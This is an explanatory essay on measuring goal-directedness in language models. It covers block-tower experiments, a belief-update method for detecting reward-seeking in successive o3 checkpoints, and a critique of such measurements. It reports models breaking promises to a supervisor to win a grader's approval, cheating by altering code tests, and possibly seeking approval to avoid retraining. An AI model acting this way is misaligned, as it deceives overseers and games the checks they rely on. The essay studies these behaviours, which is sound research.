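Everitt and colleagues split their tasks into parts and tested each part separately to find out what was attainable. Every task involved three to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high.

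| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower it can from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, although a fifth of its moves go wrong and passages from Wikipedia interrupt it | The three above, and building a given arrangement |
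| Combined | Plan and build the towers after measuring the blocks | All of the above |

Each measurement had a random error, typically a tenth of the block's height. One measurement of a 10-centimetre block would usually be off by about 1 centimetre, but the average of 16 would be off by only about a quarter of a centimetre, so a model could estimate heights much more accurately by measuring repeatedly. Everitt and colleagues recorded the errors each model made when asked only to estimate a height. They then simulated a model that made the same errors and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. They used the average height of the simulated towers as the attainable result.

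They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall somewhat short on the information-gathering and combined tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers.

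The models ranked in much the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. They also found that longer texts did not explain the drop in measuring.

A low score may have other causes. A model may not know how to combine the parts of a task, although the records suggest that the models nearly always knew how. It may also have learned during training to give short answers and finish quickly, in which case it was pursuing another goal that interfered with its work on the towers. The score measures only how well the model pursues the goal in its instructions.

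A high score also doesn't show that a model's choices depend on what they achieve. A simple program that measured every block 20 times and stacked the two tallest would score 1, but it would keep building tall towers even if they started to lose points. Everitt and colleagues come closest to changing the value of the end when they tell Gemini 2.0 Flash in its instructions that its answer doesn't matter, "so why bother". Its performance fell, especially with five blocks. Encouraging it to "really go for it" raised its performance, but not to the attainable level. Performance may have fallen after the discouraging statement because the towers had become worthless, or because the wording prompted a half-hearted style of answer.

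### Changing what a model believes

Højmark and colleagues designed a better test of what a model's choices depend on. When a model is trained by reward, an automatic grader usually scores its output. The model may learn to do what the developers or users want, or it may learn to do whatever the grader rewards, which Højmark and colleagues call "reward-seeking". The two policies produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what people want. In one of their examples, a user asked for a random odd number, a nearby block of text indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

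Stating the grader's preference in the instructions is an unreliable test, because a model may not believe the statement, or it may recognise the test and choose what it expects the experimenters to approve of. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the information stored in the model's weights by training it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents describing what different people and systems prefer. A "belief" here is information that affects what the model does, whether or not the model is conscious of it.

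The experimenters always made two copies of the model and gave them opposite beliefs. One copy learned, for example, that the grader rewards single quotation marks in computer code while users prefer double ones, and the other learned the reverse. If the experimenters had changed only the belief about the grader, a model that acted to please users might have inferred that users shared the grader's preference. The documents the models learned from described only what was preferred and never showed an AI system acting on it, so the models could not copy the behaviour.

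Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a training run that aimed at ability and included no safety training. They used three coding-style choices and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader in all three conflicts. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of the others, such as users and the law. If the later versions had merely become better at absorbing documents, one would expect the gaps in those cases to have grown too.

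A further experiment involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. The table gives how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 trials:

| Version of the model | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
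|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did in the 87 per cent condition. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour much more. The copy that learned this usually kept its promise, although it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task finished. An experimenter who saw only this copy might have thought it valued honesty for its own sake.

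This is a reversed-effect test in which the experimenters change only the believed effect of an act, not its actual effect. If a model breaks its promise to get the grader's approval, it should stop when it comes to believe that keeping the promise will get approval. Changing the belief is enough under Bennett's amendment to Taylor's rule, which says that an animal with a goal acts on the information it has about what will achieve that goal. The models also couldn't try each act and receive a new reward for it, so they had to apply what they had learned from the documents, much as a rat at the lever has to apply what it learned when the pellets made it ill.

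The test doesn't show whether approval is the model's final end. A model might seek approval for its own sake, or to prevent further training from changing it. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both. An experimenter could try to distinguish them with a changed-value test, by teaching copies of the model that the grader's scores no longer affect any model's training. A model that sought approval only to avoid being changed should then stop seeking the grader's approval.

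To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of another model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method generally identified whom each copy had been trained to please, but on three of four sets of tasks the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat by altering the tests of their code. On one matter of style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

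The trend over time, however, comes from a single training run. The extra documents might have changed the models in unintended ways, and a model that ignored the grader might only have failed to recall the documents. Højmark and colleagues also doubt that the method will work on future models that can detect when someone has altered their beliefs.

Experimenters can also interfere directly with a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in 2026. When its researchers suppressed a pattern of activity that represented the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training tasks. A reader's comment on the post *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* quotes Anthropic's assessment that the effects were "primarily superficial", mostly habits of style and presentation. The experiment shows that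 a representation of the grader influenced the behaviour, but it is weaker evidence of a goal than changing the model's beliefs, because suppressing the representation doesn't change which act would win approval.

### Whether anyone can measure a goal objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that all such measurements depend too much on the observer to be objective. The first problem they raise is how to specify the goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or keep it for later. They ask whether the mouse would chase a replacement piece, and whether it would still run to the cheese if it could eat it only later. This is a version of Scheffler's problem of multiple goals.

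A second problem is that goals are harder to infer when other agents are involved. If two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away from it, the other can't easily tell whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To predict either mouse, an observer has to model what each expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. The observer has to simplify, and may infer different goals depending on the simplification.

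Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that examining a system's internals avoids these problems, because two systems may pursue the same goal by different mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a system fits the observer's model of it. They recommend watching how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations, though they accept that the measures can be useful if researchers make their assumptions clear.

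The best reply begins with their own questions about the mouse. An experimenter can find out whether it would chase a replacement piece of cheese. As with the reversed heater, the observer chooses the question, but the behavior determines the result. Similarly, someone might dispute whether "pleasing the grader" is the best name for what o3 had learned, but that wouldn't change the difference between 78 points and 16, or the fact that later versions responded more strongly to the same change in their information.

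The experiment with small networks is also less damaging than it seems. A network's weights determine how it sorts any example, so giving each network a few examples from both tasks should reveal which one it had learned. The programs' failure shows that one way of reading the weights didn't work. Researchers have had more success reading a model's activity while it runs, as with the representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5.

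Rajcic and Søgaard are right, however, that a score such as 0.19 isn't an amount of purpose inside the mouse. MacDermott and colleagues largely agree, since they describe their measure as the evidence a particular set of outcomes provides. A narrower claim can be objective, namely that a system's behaviour depends more on one stated outcome than on another in a stated range of conditions.

### Purpose learned from text

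Language models learn from an enormous amount of text in which people pursue ends. In stories, a character who finds the door locked tries the window, and one who learns that the wine is poisoned puts down the glass. A model that had only learned to continue such text might therefore appear to pass every test of sensitivity to means and ends. This doubt didn't arise for the torpedo or the rat.

A language model could easily pass a blocked-route test by imitation, because its training text contains many examples of people trying something else. It could also pass the other two tests this way if the situation is familiar and the experimenter announces the change. To make copying harder, the experimenter could invent a game in which one nonsense word raises a lamp and another lowers it, and then swap the effects without announcing it. A model that switched words after seeing the results might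 still have learned from text how people deal with controls that stop working, but it would be applying this to the results of its own actions rather than repeating a particular passage.

At that point the origin of the ability matters less. A child may learn to open windows in hot weather by copying a parent. If the child later leaves the window shut because the air outside is hotter, the act depends on its effect, however the child learned it. Learning by imitation can therefore produce a system that passes a means-end test, just as natural selection or training by reward can.

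Imitation might also explain part of Højmark and colleagues' results. The models had presumably read about AI systems that try to please their graders, and might have been imitating them. This could explain how they knew what to do, but it explains less well why later versions did it more, since those versions differed from the earlier ones in training by reward, not in having read more.

Even when a language model passes the test, it may be unclear whether the end it pursued was its own or that of a character it was playing. Suppose a user asks a model to play a burglar in a text adventure. The burglar tries the window when the door is locked, stops pressing a switch that now sets off the alarm, and leaves the necklace behind on learning that it is glass. When the user ends the game and asks for a soup recipe, the model writes one, and the burglar's goals no longer affect what it does. Those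 goals guided the model's choices during the game, but they were not lasting ends of the model, just as a villain's ends are not those of the novelist who created him. To find an end that belongs to the model more generally, an experimenter would have to change the same means or value across many roles and tasks, including ones whose instructions never mention it.
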